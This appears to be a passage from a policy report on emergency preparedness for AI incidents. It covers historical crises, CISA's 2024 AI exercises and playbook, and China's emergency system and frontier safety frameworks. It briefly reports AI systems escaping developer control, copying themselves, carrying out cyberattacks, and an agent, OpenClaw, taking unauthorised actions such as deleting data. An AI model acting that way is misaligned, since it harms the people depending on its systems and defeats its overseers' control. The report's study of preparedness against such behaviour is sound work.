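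So the Treasury used one of the memo's options, though not the one Paulson preferred, and officials wrote the terms at the last minute. The months of discussion probably helped them change course because they had already compared the alternatives, but the breadth of the law was at least as important.

It also weakened democratic scrutiny. Swagel insists that the request to buy assets was sincere, and says that a plan to buy bank shares would have won no Republican votes in the House. But Jester and colleagues write that Paulson had told Bush before the second vote that buying shares would probably be necessary. Legislators who relied on the public case for the bill were approving a programme that Paulson already doubted would be enough.

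All these writers are defending decisions they helped to make. Jester and colleagues say that the bank programme largely achieved its aim and that taxpayers made an overall profit. The Congressional Oversight Panel (2009), which the act created, was less satisfied, and six months after the act passed it was still asking what the Treasury's strategy was.

Two smaller episodes from the same crisis are better evidence that preparation helps. In July 2008 Congress gave a regulator stronger powers to take control of Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac, the two government-sponsored companies behind much of the American mortgage market. Swagel writes that nobody expected to use those powers soon, but the regulator took over both companies on 7 September. In October 2007 Treasury staff designed a subsidy to help people keep their homes, but could not get political support for it. The Obama administration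 adopted a refined version in March 2009, after its designers had left office.

### WannaCry and the new cyber agency

The next test came in May 2017, when a program called WannaCry began encrypting files and demanding payment to unlock them. Within a day it had infected more than 200,000 computers in 100 countries, according to Wilkinson and colleagues. It disrupted about a third of National Health Service trusts in England, forced hospitals to cancel appointments and cost the service £92 million.

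Britain had made some preparations. The government had opened the National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) the previous October to bring its technical experts together. Microsoft had released a patch in March for the flaw that the attack used, but many organisations, including parts of the health service, had not installed it. The health department had a plan for responding to a cyberattack. The National Audit Office, which audits British public spending, later found that the department had never tested the plan locally, so it was unclear at first who should lead.

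Private security providers led the initial response in coordination with the NCSC. Much of the information moved through informal contacts, which Wilkinson and colleagues consider agile and effective. Hospitals outside those networks fared worse. Some had not heard from the centre in time, so they shut down their own systems as a precaution, which added to the disruption.

An independent researcher found a web address in the program's code and registered it, which stopped the spread that evening. Nobody had planned this step, and such people are easy to leave out of an official plan. The NCSC could help outsiders share what they knew, but the government was lucky that one of them found a way to stop the spread on the first day.

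After the attack, Britain centralised its response to cyber emergencies. Internationally, the attack strengthened the view that states should not target hospitals, but it led to few new rules. Wilkinson and colleagues attribute the lack of new rules to there being no institution with jurisdiction or a prepared procedure.

### The pandemic exercises of 2019

American officials rehearsed a pandemic response months before COVID-19 emerged. The Department of Health and Human Services (HHS) ran a series of exercises called Crimson Contagion, which ended with a simulation from 13 to 16 August 2019. Participants included the White House National Security Council, 19 federal bodies, 12 states, 15 tribal nations and pueblos, 74 local health departments and regional coalitions, 87 hospitals and more than 100 private-sector health partners. More than 35 emergency operations centres opened for the exercise.

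In the scenario, tourists caught a new strain of bird flu in China and carried it home, and American doctors first detected it in Chicago. The exercise began 47 days after the fictional first US case. Forecasters in the exercise expected 110 million illnesses, 7.7 million hospital admissions and 586,000 deaths in the United States.

HHS's *Crimson Contagion 2019 Functional Exercise After-Action Report* (2020) concluded that the department was supposed to lead the federal response but had no mechanism for giving other departments tasks and lacked the money to reimburse them. FEMA, the federal emergency agency, had a disaster fund, but participants could not agree whether the law allowed its use for a naturally occurring disease. HHS estimated that it would need more than $10 billion immediately for vaccines and other supplies. The country could not make enough masks, needles or medicines for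 itself, and other countries would be competing for the same imports.

HHS and FEMA kept their information in incompatible systems. Because both sent briefings to the White House, people were unsure which were official. States did not know how to request supplies, and they caused further confusion by closing schools at different times.

Civil society ran the other exercise, Event 201, in New York on 18 October 2019. The organisers were the Johns Hopkins Center for Health Security, the World Economic Forum and the Bill & Melinda Gates Foundation. Fifteen people from business, government and public health discussed a fictional coronavirus that spread from pigs to people in Brazil and killed 65 million within 18 months. The organisers recommended that governments and companies plan together to share supplies, keep travel and trade moving, develop vaccines and counter false information.

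The organisers of Event 201 streamed it publicly online. When a real coronavirus appeared weeks later, some people took the exercise as evidence that the organisers had planned the pandemic, and the Johns Hopkins centre had to explain that the exercise was not a prediction. HHS, by contrast, restricted the after-action report on Crimson Contagion to people who needed to know, and released it only in September 2020 after a freedom of information request. Hospitals and suppliers outside that exercise had not heard about the shortages it identified, so they could not prepare for them.

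### Why the exercises did not prevent the failures of 2020

One reason was a lack of time, since nobody could have built a mask industry in the three weeks available. The covering letter to the Crimson Contagion report is dated 9 December 2019. The US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) learned of an outbreak in China on 30 December, according to the Senate Homeland Security and Governmental Affairs Committee (2022).

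Time is only part of the explanation, because officials and experts had warned about poor planning for decades, as the Senate committee notes. GAO's *Biodefense* (2021) records that federal agencies had also written a range of response plans for biological incidents. The exercise gave HHS a list of problems, but fixing the biggest ones required new legal authority and billions of dollars, which only Congress could supply. Congress approved its first emergency funding, $8.3 billion, on 5 March 2020, more than six weeks after the first confirmed US case. On 13 March, Trump declared a nationwide emergency under the disaster law, which in practice settled the argument about FEMA's fund.

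The scenario also skipped the early weeks, which mattered most. By day 47, the players knew what the disease was and the government had declared an emergency. In early 2020, officials had to recognise the threat and find out how far it had spread, but the CDC's first test kits did not work properly in many laboratories. An exercise that began with the first ambiguous reports might have exposed this weakness in testing.

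Preparation also depended on leaders willing to act on it. The Democratic majority of the Senate Homeland Security and Governmental Affairs Committee concluded in a report that the Trump administration's initial response did not reflect the severity of the crisis, though the majority had a political interest in that conclusion. HuffPost, relaying the *New York Times*, reported that the administration had done little about many of the exercise's lessons.

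In 2004 Congress had allowed the FDA to authorise unapproved tests, medicines and vaccines during an emergency, and this power proved more useful than either exercise. The agency used it for the first COVID-19 vaccines in December 2020. But in February 2020 the same procedure had held back laboratories that had developed their own tests, until the FDA relaxed it at the end of the month.

International preparation worked no better. Wilkinson and colleagues describe the World Health Organization (WHO) as already weak before the pandemic, with no means of enforcement. Governments chose their own strategies and competed for vaccines. The official death toll is more than 7 million, and estimates of excess deaths range from 19.2 million to 36.3 million. Countries have since adopted a Pandemic Agreement, but its guidance on sharing vaccines and financing preparedness is missing or non-binding.

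### When reforms last

Drawing on the 2008 financial crisis, WannaCry and COVID-19, Wilkinson and colleagues expect a crisis to produce lasting governance when the problem is clear and undeniable, the harm falls equally on all the major powers, experts in the field already have legitimacy, and existing institutions can coordinate a response. They also stress that someone needs enough recognised authority to act quickly, and that the main parties' interests must stay aligned long enough to secure the reforms.

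Applying the four main conditions to all five episodes takes some judgement:

| Crisis | Clear problem | Harm shared by major powers | Experts with legitimacy | Institution ready to act | What lasted |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Elixir deaths, 1937 | Yes | No | Yes | FDA, with a bill in Congress | Safety review before sale |
| Attacks of 11 September 2001 | Yes | No | Disputed | Justice Department | Most of the new surveillance powers |
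| Financial crisis, 2008 | Yes | Mostly | Mostly | Central banks and finance ministries | Stricter bank rules and a new international board |
| WannaCry, 2017 | Yes | Partly | Yes | NCSC in Britain, none internationally | British reforms, few international rules |
| COVID-19, 2020 | Disputed | Yes | Disputed | WHO, without enforcement powers | A weak international agreement |

Of the possible explanations for why some crises led to reform, the presence of an existing institution fits best. In 2008 the G20 group of large economies and the national regulators already existed, and governments turned an existing forum into the Financial Stability Board, which still monitors the world's financial system. They also agreed on new rules, Basel III, for how much capital banks must hold. WannaCry is the clearest comparison, because the same attack led to reform in Britain, which had an agency in place,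 but to little change internationally, where there was no such agency.

Shared harm is a weaker predictor. The laws of 1938 and 2001 did not need it, since a single country could pass them. Treaties do not consistently follow it either, although the condition sounds more plausible for them. COVID-19 struck every major power and still produced little. The Chernobyl nuclear accident of 1986 did its worst damage in the Soviet Union, yet governments agreed two conventions on nuclear emergencies within five months. The financial crisis also harmed countries less equally than Wilkinson and colleagues suggest, since Chinese and Canadian banks largely escaped it.

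The conditions should fit the 2008 crisis, WannaCry and COVID-19, because Wilkinson and colleagues derived them from those cases. The two older episodes are a more independent check, though both concern national law, which the conditions were not meant to explain. There is also a risk of circular reasoning, because the WHO was an existing institution with established procedures, and it is easy to call it too weak after seeing the result. Using the conditions to predict anything about AI would require judging before a crisis whether a given AI safety institute is strong enough.

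Reforms can also last without being fair or wise. Most of the PATRIOT Act's surveillance powers outlived the emergency, partly because agencies had come to rely on them. After 2008, richer countries wrote most of the new financial rules. Wilkinson and colleagues note that poorer countries had little say, although the crisis had hurt them too.

### The crises that changed little

Famous cases make preparation seem to succeed more often than it does. People remember the elixir deaths because a law followed, and historians then looked for the bill that came before it. Disasters that led to no reform get far less study, as do drafts that were never adopted.

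It is easy to find crises that did not lead to major reform. In December 2012 a gunman killed 20 children and six adults at Sandy Hook Elementary School in Connecticut. The cause was clear, the public was horrified, and senators from both parties soon proposed a bill to extend background checks on gun buyers. The bill failed in April 2013 with 54 of the 60 Senate votes it needed. In 2017 the credit agency Equifax lost personal data on about 147 million Americans, and Congress still did not pass a general privacy law. Wilkinson and colleagues give climate change as an example of a crisis whose remedies fall far short of the problem.

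Congress refused many proposed surveillance powers after the Oklahoma City bombing but granted similar ones after 11 September. The proposals were available both times, so the size of the second attack and the politics around it must explain much of the difference.

A better test would list every serious disaster in a field over several decades, including forgotten ones, and record which proposals were ready when each one struck. Researchers could then compare how often reform followed when a draft was ready and when none was. Even that comparison would probably overstate how much drafts help, because people put the most work into bills that already have powerful supporters, and those bills might have passed anyway.

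## The first joint AI exercises and the CISA playbook

In June 2024 the US government and some of the companies that build and protect AI systems rehearsed their response to a cyberattack on one. The Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), which helps defend civilian government networks and essential services, ran the exercise and used it to write a playbook. The playbook relied on companies volunteering information, a law that made sharing it safer for them, and CISA having enough staff to respond. Congress has since let the law lapse twice, and CISA has lost about a third of its workforce.

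### How a tabletop exercise works

Organisers first decide what they want to find out, such as whether a hospital software company would know which agency to call. They then invent a crisis to test it. The scenario might be that someone has tampered with an AI model that sorts patient referrals, and it now marks some urgent cases as routine. The players are people whose jobs would matter in a real emergency, and they bring their actual plans and contact lists. A facilitator describes the first signs of trouble and asks each player what they would do.

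The facilitator adds pieces of new information, called "injects", at set times. After 20 minutes, a second hospital reports the same fault. Later the software company learns that the altered model came from a public library that thousands of other firms use, and then a journalist calls. A good inject forces a decision. If the engineers want to keep the model running to study the attack, and the hospital wants to switch it off, the facilitator asks who decides and on what authority. Evaluators record the answers and the questions that nobody could answer.

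Before they leave the room, players usually discuss what went wrong. The organisers then write an after-action report, which should give each problem an owner and a deadline. Assigning these is easy to neglect, and without them the same problems turn up in the next exercise.

A tabletop exercise needs only a room and half a day, and it is good at exposing disagreements about who is in charge. But the players only describe what they would do, so it cannot show whether a backup system works or whether an official will answer the phone at night. A functional exercise, such as the Crimson Contagion pandemic simulation of 2019, is closer to a real response because staff open operations centres and send real messages. Organisers of either kind can choose a scenario that their own institution would handle well. A smooth tabletop exercise is therefore weak evidence that a response would work. Failure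 is more informative, because people who cannot agree on a leader during an exercise are unlikely to agree on one in an emergency.

### The two exercises of 2024

CISA held its first AI exercise on 13 June 2024 at a Microsoft office in Reston, Virginia. It lasted four hours and brought together more than 50 specialists from government and industry, according to CISA. The agency's Joint Cyber Defense Collaborative (JCDC), which plans cyber defence with private companies, led the discussion.

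Thirteen companies are on the published list of participants, including OpenAI, Microsoft, Amazon Web Services, Nvidia, Palantir and several firms that specialise in AI security. The FBI, the National Security Agency and the defence and justice departments also took part. Anthropic, Google and Meta are not on the list, although it ends with "other leading technology firms". CyberScoop (2024) reported that the Australian, British, Canadian and New Zealand cyber security centres attended as observers.

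The players worked through a cyber incident involving an AI-enabled system and practised passing information between their organisations. CISA did not disclose the scenario, which Axios' *Microsoft, OpenAI, Nvidia join feds for first AI attack simulation* (2024) describes as standard practice. Secrecy hides weaknesses from attackers, but it also prevents outsiders from judging how hard the test was. More than 50 people took part in the four-hour exercise, so each had less than five minutes to speak on average.

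The clearest result was a better contact list. Clayton Romans, a JCDC official, told Axios that the exercise had helped CISA work out whom to call at the companies, and the companies work out whom to call in government. In an emergency, an outdated or missing contact can delay the response by hours.

A second exercise followed in September 2024 at the San Francisco headquarters of Scale AI, a company that prepares data for training and testing AI models. It simulated an AI security incident in financial services. CISA had said in June that the next exercise would include companies that build AI into critical infrastructure.

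The published list of participants for June includes no civil-society organisation. The subject was technical, and CISA may have wanted people who could speak freely about weaknesses. But officials and suppliers on their own are less likely to spend much time on when to tell the public, or what to do if a company plays down its own mistake.

### What the playbook asks of a company

CISA published its *AI Cybersecurity Collaboration Playbook* on 14 January 2025, six days before the Biden administration left office. It covers events that threaten the confidentiality, integrity or availability of an AI system or connected systems. Stealing a copy of a model breaches its confidentiality, tampering with it damages its integrity, and taking it offline affects its availability. The playbook does not cover a model that works as its developer built it but gives a user dangerous advice about biology.

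Sharing information is voluntary, but a company that finds a problem should tell CISA what happened, how and when it noticed, which AI model and other systems are affected, and who else might be at risk. It should add any technical traces of the attacker, the steps it has taken, the help it wants and a contact. It can send this through CISA's online reporting page, and JCDC partners can also contact the collaborative directly.

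The sender also uses the Traffic Light Protocol to mark how widely the information may be shared. Red restricts it to its recipients, amber lets them share it within their organisation and with clients who need it, green opens it to the wider security community, and clear allows publication.

Legal protection comes from the Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015, confusingly also called CISA. The law covers "cyber threat indicators", which are technical facts about an attack or a weakness, and "defensive measures" against them. Brown (2026), in *Congress Reauthorizes CISA 2015 Through September*, lists the main protections. Companies that share such information get an antitrust exemption and keep attorney-client privilege, and the government must treat their commercial information as confidential. The law also limits how regulators may use what they receive. In return, companies must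 remove personal details unrelated to the threat.

This protection has gaps. As Geltzer (2025) explains in *Critical National Security Law, CISA 2015, Set To Expire*, a company is protected from lawsuits for monitoring its network but not for operating a defensive measure. If it blocks a suspicious system and disrupts a customer's business, the customer may still sue. The law also protects a company for sharing information, but not for any carelessness that let the attacker in.

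### An invented incident, step by step

Suppose the attack on the hospital referral model really happened. On a Saturday morning an engineer at the software company notices that the model has been ranking chest pain below routine check-ups. She compares the model file with an older copy and finds that someone has altered it. The company tells its hospital customers to sort referrals by hand.

She then fills in the playbook's checklist with the model's version, the time of the first wrong ranking and a digital fingerprint of the altered file, which lets others search for the same file without seeing any patient data. She deletes the patients' names, marks the report amber and sends it to CISA.

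CISA's analysts compare the report with others and find a similar one from an insurer. They contact the library that distributed the model, and the FBI starts looking for the attacker. By Sunday CISA has warned other users without naming the software company, and the library has removed the file.

The playbook works well here because everyone wants the same thing. If the library doubted the evidence and refused to remove the file, CISA could publish a warning but could not simply order the removal. The playbook also does not settle who pays for the extra hospital staff or who tells patients that their treatment was late. Nobody in the chain of messages represents those patients, who have the most at stake.

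It would fit less well with the runaway model described at the start of this report. A cloud company could report the break-in as an ordinary attack, but the developer would have to report its own product as the attacker. The developer might hesitate because the law would not protect it from claims over the damage.

### A law that keeps expiring

Congress gave the information-sharing law a ten-year sunset clause, and since the first term ended it has agreed only to short extensions:

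| Date | What happened |
|---|---|
| 30 September 2025 | The original term ended, and the law lapsed as the government shut down |
| November 2025 | Congress extended it to 30 January 2026 as part of the deal to reopen the government |
| 30 January 2026 | The law lapsed again |
| 3 February 2026 | Trump signed an extension to 30 September 2026, backdated to the first lapse |
| September 2026 | Congress extended it to 11 December 2026 in a stopgap funding bill |

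The lapses seem to have done little immediate damage. Computer Weekly's *US punts renewal of threat data sharing law to September* judged that the autumn 2025 lapse had a limited effect on sharing. FDD (2026), a Washington think tank, found that some companies said they would keep sharing, while others would not say whether they would. Companies probably expected Congress to restore the law, and the backdating eventually covered what they had shared in the meantime. They might be more reluctant to disclose a serious AI failure that could lead to lawsuits, because a lawyer who is unsure whether the company is protected has good reason to advise waiting.

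Senator Rand Paul, the Republican who chairs the Senate committee responsible for the law, has held up an otherwise bipartisan renewal because he wants it to address his concerns about free speech, according to Federal News Network's *CR extends cyber info sharing law through December* (2026). The law's sunset clause gives a single senator leverage over a protection that companies need to rely on, whereas the PATRIOT Act's sunset clauses made Congress reconsider government powers over citizens.

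The House's version of the annual defence bill includes a longer renewal, which would extend the information-sharing law through 2035 and add a definition of AI. MeriTalk's *Industry Coalition Presses Congress for 10-Year Cyber Sharing Law Extension* reports that 35 business associations wrote in support on 1 November. But in July, a motion to open debate on the Senate's version had won only 50 of the 60 votes it needed, with 46 against. After the midterms, Legal 500's *The 2026 Midterms And The National Security Outlook* (2026) still described the bill's future as uncertain. As of 23 November, the current law was due to expire on 11 December, according to Bureaucracy Times' *Congress Has Let the Government's Cyber Info-Sharing Law Lapse Twice* (2026).

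Rules under a separate federal law will require larger companies in 16 critical sectors to report serious cyber incidents to CISA within 72 hours. The rules were in final review in October 2026, and National Law Review's *CIRCIA Final Rule Nears Completion* (2026) predicts that they will take effect in early 2027. They will not replace voluntary sharing, which also covers suspicions and weaknesses that have not yet caused an incident.

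### Legal cover for meetings, and the people to hold them

Companies also need protection when they meet officials as a group. American law generally requires committees that advise the federal government to meet in public and publish their papers, which makes it hard to discuss how a power grid could be attacked. For almost 20 years, the Critical Infrastructure Partnership Advisory Council (CIPAC) gave companies and agencies an exemption, but the Department of Homeland Security abolished the council in March 2025.

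The department planned a successor called ANCHOR. In February 2026, FDD reported that companies still had no confirmation that it would offer the same legal protection. Nick Andersen, a senior CISA official, was discussing improvements to the old council that month, and CyberScoop's *What's next for DHS's forthcoming replacement critical infrastructure protection panel* described the replacement as forthcoming. CISA could hold some meetings without ANCHOR, but companies had lost a familiar way to plan together in private.

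CISA also had fewer people to do the planning. Its workforce fell from about 3,400 to about 2,400 during 2025, through buyouts, dismissals and resignations. The agency needs staff to check incoming reports, notice when two describe the same attack and keep the contact list up to date. When people who attended an exercise leave, the agency also loses the relationships they built there.

In November 2026 House Republicans introduced a bill to pilot a program that would bring AI specialists into CISA from national laboratories, universities and companies. According to ExecutiveGov's *House Republicans Introduce Bills to Address AI Cyberthreats*, another of their bills would create a National Cyber and AI Investigations Board inside the agency to find the causes of major incidents, with no power to regulate or punish. Both bills will expire when the current Congress ends in early January unless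 they pass first, though they could be reintroduced in the next Congress.

### The planned AI centre and Gold Eagle

The Trump administration's AI Action Plan of July 2025 called for an AI Information Sharing and Analysis Center, or AI-ISAC, to share information about AI threats. Banking, electricity and other industries already have such centres, whose members warn one another about attacks. Cybersecurity Dive reports that the plan gave the job of creating the AI-ISAC to the Department of Homeland Security, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation and the Office of the National Cyber Director. Under the plan, officials were also to add AI to the government's existing playbooks for cyber incidents.

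CNAS (2026), another Washington think tank, uses a cyberattack to illustrate why the government wants such a channel. AI carried out most of the attack, and humans only supervised. Anthropic detected it through its own monitoring, so officials depended on the company to tell them.

The centre was slow to appear. In February 2026 Andersen described an "ongoing policy dialogue" and said he knew of no completion date, according to Nextgov's *AI info-sharing center is in development, CISA official says* (2026). One of the three bodies responsible, the Office of the National Cyber Director, has since changed leaders. Trump dismissed Sean Cairncross, and Kirsten Davies had replaced him by November, according to Cybernews' *Treasury, CIA, ODNI, FBI hacked*.

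On 14 July 2026 the White House launched Gold Eagle, a clearinghouse for software flaws, under an executive order Trump had signed in June. The Treasury, CISA and the Pentagon run it, and AI developers and infrastructure companies take part voluntarily. New AI models can find software flaws faster than people can repair them. Gold Eagle's staff check reported flaws, remove duplicates and help decide which to fix first, according to Mondaq's *AI-Driven Vulnerability Sharing*. This could prevent some attacks, but it is not a plan for responding to a model that has escaped its developer's control.

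In *AI-powered vulnerability clearinghouse faces deep skepticism, major challenges* (Geller, 2026), experts say the government oversold Gold Eagle, though they think it could help organisations prioritise repairs. A cybersecurity lawyer warns in *The catch in Trump's new bank cybersecurity hub* (Pape, 2026) that a bank that reports its weaknesses could expose itself to regulators or lawsuits. The business groups that lobbied for the 2015 law said the administration had made clear that Gold Eagle depends on that law's protections, so this newest part of the American arrangement has the same expiry date as the rest.

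### Exercises by other governments

Some public bodies had rehearsed narrower AI problems before CISA did. Before the 2024 election, Arizona's secretary of state ran exercises in which local officials responded to faked recordings. The European Union's cybersecurity agency, ENISA, holds a large exercise called Cyber Europe every two years. The June 2024 edition simulated attacks on energy companies. AI was not its main subject, but participants practised much of what they would need to do in an AI-driven attack on a power grid.

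In 2025 the public AI safety institutes of several countries, including Britain, Japan and Singapore, ran what they called joint testing exercises. They ran the same tests on AI models and compared results. The third round tested AI agents, which carry out tasks with little supervision. These exercises help governments agree on what a model can do, but participants don't rehearse alerting a minister, persuading a cloud company to cut off a customer or deciding what to tell the public.

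Governments often keep crisis exercises confidential, as CISA did with its scenario, so there may have been other exercises in 2025 and 2026 unknown to outsiders. AI companies also held private exercises in 2026. If civil-society groups never hear about an exercise, they cannot check whether anyone fixed the problems it exposed. Organisers could invite one or two independent evaluators, bound by the same confidentiality rules as the companies, and publish the list of problems without the technical details.

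## China's emergency response system and its AI developers

The American playbook depends on companies volunteering information under a law that Congress keeps letting expire. China already had a compulsory emergency system for floods, epidemics and cyberattacks, and its officials have been extending it to AI since 2024. The system specifies who gives orders, but it provides weaker means of identifying dangerous models before they do harm. Outsiders can rarely check how well it works.

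### One plan and three systems

In 2003 Chinese officials concealed the early spread of SARS, a deadly respiratory disease. The government then rebuilt its emergency management around a formula called "One Plan, Three Systems". The "plan" is a hierarchy of written plans in which the central government, provinces, cities, counties and many companies each have their own. The three systems are the institutions that take command, the procedures they follow and the laws that give them authority.

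The most important of those laws is the 2007 Emergency Response Law. Its four phases are prevention and preparedness, monitoring and early warning, response and rescue, and recovery and reconstruction.

In February 2025 China replaced its national emergency plan for the first time in nearly 20 years. The Communist Party's Central Committee and the State Council, China's cabinet, issued the new plan jointly, which gave it unusually high standing, according to *人工智能赋能应急管理体系和能力，筑牢国家安全发展防线* (Peking University Institute of Urban Governance, 2025).

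The text, printed in Zhengzhou Daily (2025), divides emergencies into natural disasters, accidents, public health emergencies and threats to public security. It grades the first three types by harm and reach as ordinary, relatively serious, serious or exceptionally serious. A county normally commands the response to an ordinary emergency, a city to a relatively serious one, and a province to the two highest grades. If a local government can't cope, the level above takes over, and the national leadership can create a special command for the worst cases. Everyone who arrives at the scene takes orders from the same commander.

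The plan also sets duties and, as written, covers most of what preparedness planning needs to cover. An organisation that has an emergency must try to contain it and report it truthfully to the local authorities, who may not delay, falsify or suppress the report. If the event could grow into one of the two highest grades, those authorities must pass the report upwards at once, whatever its current grade. After a serious emergency, officials should normally hold a press conference within 24 hours. Governments compensate owners for property they requisition, and officials who fail to write or rehearse their plans can face punishment.

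### Where AI appears in the national plan

The plan mentions AI security only once, in a list of things officials should monitor, which also include weather, earthquakes, infectious diseases, food safety, unusual financial movements and network data security. Zhang and colleagues take this as evidence that China classifies AI incidents alongside natural disasters and is seriously considering catastrophic AI risks. That is an overstatement, because the plan does not include AI in its examples of any of the four types of emergency.

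The omission affects who would take charge. The plan counts cybersecurity, data security and information security incidents as accidents, and makes the national internet regulator responsible for coordinating the response. Most AI incidents would probably go to that regulator. But the National Health Commission would lead if someone used AI to make a pathogen, and the Ministry of Emergency Management would lead if an AI system caused a factory explosion. Officials who did not yet know what kind of incident they were facing might start with the wrong agency, although the national leadership could then put a joint command above all the agencies.

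The plan gives no reason for adding AI, but government bodies were already working on AI risks. In September 2024 TC260, the committee that writes China's cybersecurity standards, published an AI Safety Governance Framework with the national computer emergency team. The framework listed the spread of weapons of mass destruction and the loss of human control as risks. In December TC260 released a draft guide to AI emergencies, and the national plan followed two months later. In April 2025 President Xi Jinping told the Politburo, the Party's top leadership, that China should set up technical monitoring, early warning and emergency response for AI.

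TC260 issued the final emergency guidelines in September 2025. They are advisory and apply to companies that offer generative AI services. According to Zhang and colleagues, the guidelines sort incidents into four levels of severity and ten categories taken from an existing cybersecurity standard. The incidents include AI-generated cyberattacks, model tampering, and hidden backdoors. Following the law's four phases, the guidelines advise companies to prepare in advance, monitor their models' inputs and outputs automatically and in real time, act quickly when they find a problem, and assess their response afterwards.

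A severity scale helps a company decide how urgently to respond to an incident. It is much less useful when a model has just become capable of helping someone make a pathogen, because no incident has happened yet.

China's binding rules don't fill this gap. Since August 2023, a company whose public AI service could influence opinion or mobilise people has had to register it and pass a security assessment before release. A national standard from April 2025 lists 31 risks to test for, mainly banned content, discrimination, unfair commercial practices, and threats to individual rights and reliability. TC260 updated its governance framework in September 2025. Jiang (2025) explains in *Framework seeks to keep AI in line* that the new version moved from a fixed list of risks to managing them throughout a system's life. The new framework warns more explicitly about loss of control, but it is not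 binding either.

### Capability tests as early warning

Zhang and colleagues propose to fill the gap with frontier safety frameworks, in which a developer publishes which dangerous capabilities it tests for and what it will do if it finds them. They argue that the idea, which Western companies developed, fits the first two phases of the Chinese system.

Suppose a developer is worried that its models could help an amateur make a biological weapon. Before training the next model, it sets a threshold for how much help would be too much and decides which safeguards it would need if a model reached it. It tests its models at set intervals. If a model comes close to the threshold, the developer tightens security and tells the regulator. If the model crosses the threshold and the safeguards aren't ready, the developer doesn't release it. Zhang and colleagues compare this to China's earthquake administration,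 which monitors seismic activity to warn people early.

They also suggest measures for the other phases:

| Phase | General national plan | What Zhang and colleagues suggest for AI |
|---|---|---|
| Prevention and preparedness | Find and register hazards, write plans, rehearse them | Set capability thresholds with matching safeguards, and open contact lines between developers and officials |
| Monitoring and early warning | Combine data from many sources and issue colour-coded warnings | Test models regularly, watch for suspicious requests, and look for signs of models copying themselves |
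| Response and rescue | Put one commander in charge, evacuate and treat people | Restrict or suspend the model and report the incident |
| Recovery and reconstruction | Compensate, investigate and rebuild | Review mistakes without blaming individuals, update safety policies and rehearse past incidents |

The proposal would not need a new agency, because Chinese developers already submit documents and test results before they release a public model. Regulators could add a frontier safety framework to those documents and include tests for catastrophic risks in the assessment. There is some precedent in a February 2024 draft of the security standard, which included an instruction for developers to consider whether AI might copy itself, write malware or help make biological and chemical weapons.

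The comparison with earthquakes is limited because a capability test estimates what a model might do in someone else's hands, while a seismometer records movement in the ground. Seismologists also don't lose money by issuing a warning, but a developer that chooses its own tests and thresholds has a commercial reason to choose ones its model will pass. Zhang and colleagues acknowledge this problem and add that the tests will miss dangers nobody has thought of. They want the state to make the frameworks compulsory, partly because companies can weaken voluntary promises.

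Open models are a bigger problem in China than this proposal suggests. DeepSeek and Alibaba publish the weights of many of their models, so anyone can download and run them. If a later test shows that one of these models is dangerous, the developer can't suspend access to the copies. The danger has to be identified before release, so the assessment at registration matters far more than any monitoring afterwards.

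### What Chinese developers have published

Three Chinese companies, Zhipu, MiniMax and 01.AI, promised at the Seoul AI summit in May 2024 to publish frontier safety frameworks. METR, an American non-profit that tests AI models, found in December 2025 that none of them had done so. Zhang and colleagues repeated that finding in the version of their paper for a June 2026 conference. Five of the 17 signatories from other countries had not published a framework either.

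The most detailed Chinese document is the Frontier AI Risk Management Framework, published in July 2025 by Shanghai AI Laboratory, a non-profit research institute, and Concordia AI, a social enterprise. It covers cyberattacks, biological threats and loss of control, and sets two kinds of threshold. When a model approaches a "yellow line", the developer should add protection and oversight before continuing. A "red line" marks an unacceptable risk, such as making harmful biological agents easier to obtain and spread, and crossing one can lead to limits on further development or release. The framework recommends predicting a model's abilities before training, testing it before release and monitoring it afterwards. It is intended as an example for developers to adopt.

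The large commercial developers have made more general promises. In December 2024, 17 companies, including Alibaba, Baidu, ByteDance and DeepSeek, signed safety commitments through a state-backed industry alliance. They agreed to test models before release and throughout their life cycle, and to fix weaknesses promptly. An updated version in July 2025 added five signatories and a promise to assess the misuse of AI in frontier fields. The commitments do not specify which test result would stop a release.

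Some companies may do more in private. DeepSeek has reportedly tested its models for self-replication and cyberattack skills, but it has not published the results. Concordia AI surveyed 13 Chinese developers and found that only three had published any results from risk tests. The China Academy of Information and Communications Technology (CAICT) is a research institute affiliated with the government. Its *人工智能安全治理蓝皮书* (2026) describes defences against AI risks as still exploratory and says that companies urgently need an overall framework for action.

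### Clear orders and few outside checks

China's biggest advantage is that a commander can give orders, which CISA could not do in the hospital referral model example. In an emergency, a Chinese commander can take over private property and direct every organisation at the scene. The four grades also give officials shared terms for deciding when to pass a problem upwards.

There is little public evidence that anyone has used these arrangements for a serious AI emergency. The closest case involves OpenClaw, an open-source AI agent that spread through Chinese technology companies and local governments in early 2026. In February the industry ministry warned through its vulnerability database that the agent could take unauthorised actions. In March the national computer emergency team said OpenClaw might misread an instruction and delete emails or important production data. Also in March, regulators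 restricted its use in state-owned companies and government agencies. The industry alliance told organisations to monitor such agents in real time and shut them down when they misbehaved.

Several official bodies reacted within weeks and gave similar advice, but their responses were mostly warnings and restrictions inside state-controlled organisations. The episode did not test whether the government could contain a model already causing widespread harm, or whether a leading developer would report an embarrassing failure.

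That kind of report matters most, and China has handled it poorly. In January 2020, police in Wuhan reprimanded the doctor Li Wenliang for warning colleagues about what turned out to be COVID-19. National rules already forbade officials from concealing emergencies, and the new plan repeats the ban. But local officials who expect to be punished for the emergency itself still have a reason to conceal it. An engineer at an AI company who found a dangerous model might face similar pressure from both the employer and the local government.

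Independent civil society could give that engineer another way to raise the alarm, but China leaves little room for it. The national plan provides for volunteers and social organisations to help with rescue work under official direction, and lets commanders consult experts. Official teams investigate the worst emergencies, and nobody outside the state has the job of checking their conclusions. Concordia AI and university researchers influence policy, but they work with officials and would find it hard to campaign against them.

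### The Venice statement

Chinese scientists have been freer to speak internationally. In September 2024, Chinese and Western researchers met in Venice for the International Dialogues on AI Safety and signed a statement calling on governments to create institutions for AI emergency preparedness. The Chinese signatories included the computer scientist Andrew Yao, the technologist Zhang Hongjiang and Xue Lan, who chairs China's expert committee on AI governance. Yoshua Bengio, who leads the *International AI Safety Report*, was among the Western signatories.

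They proposed an international body that would bring together national AI safety authorities and get countries to adopt a minimum set of measures. Developers would register their models and disclose information about them. Governments would also agree on "tripwires", conditions that would trigger further action. The scientists couldn't commit any government to this, but Xue's position gave the idea a route to Chinese officials. TC260 released its draft emergency guide three months later, though there is no evidence that the statement caused it.

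### The US-China incident channel

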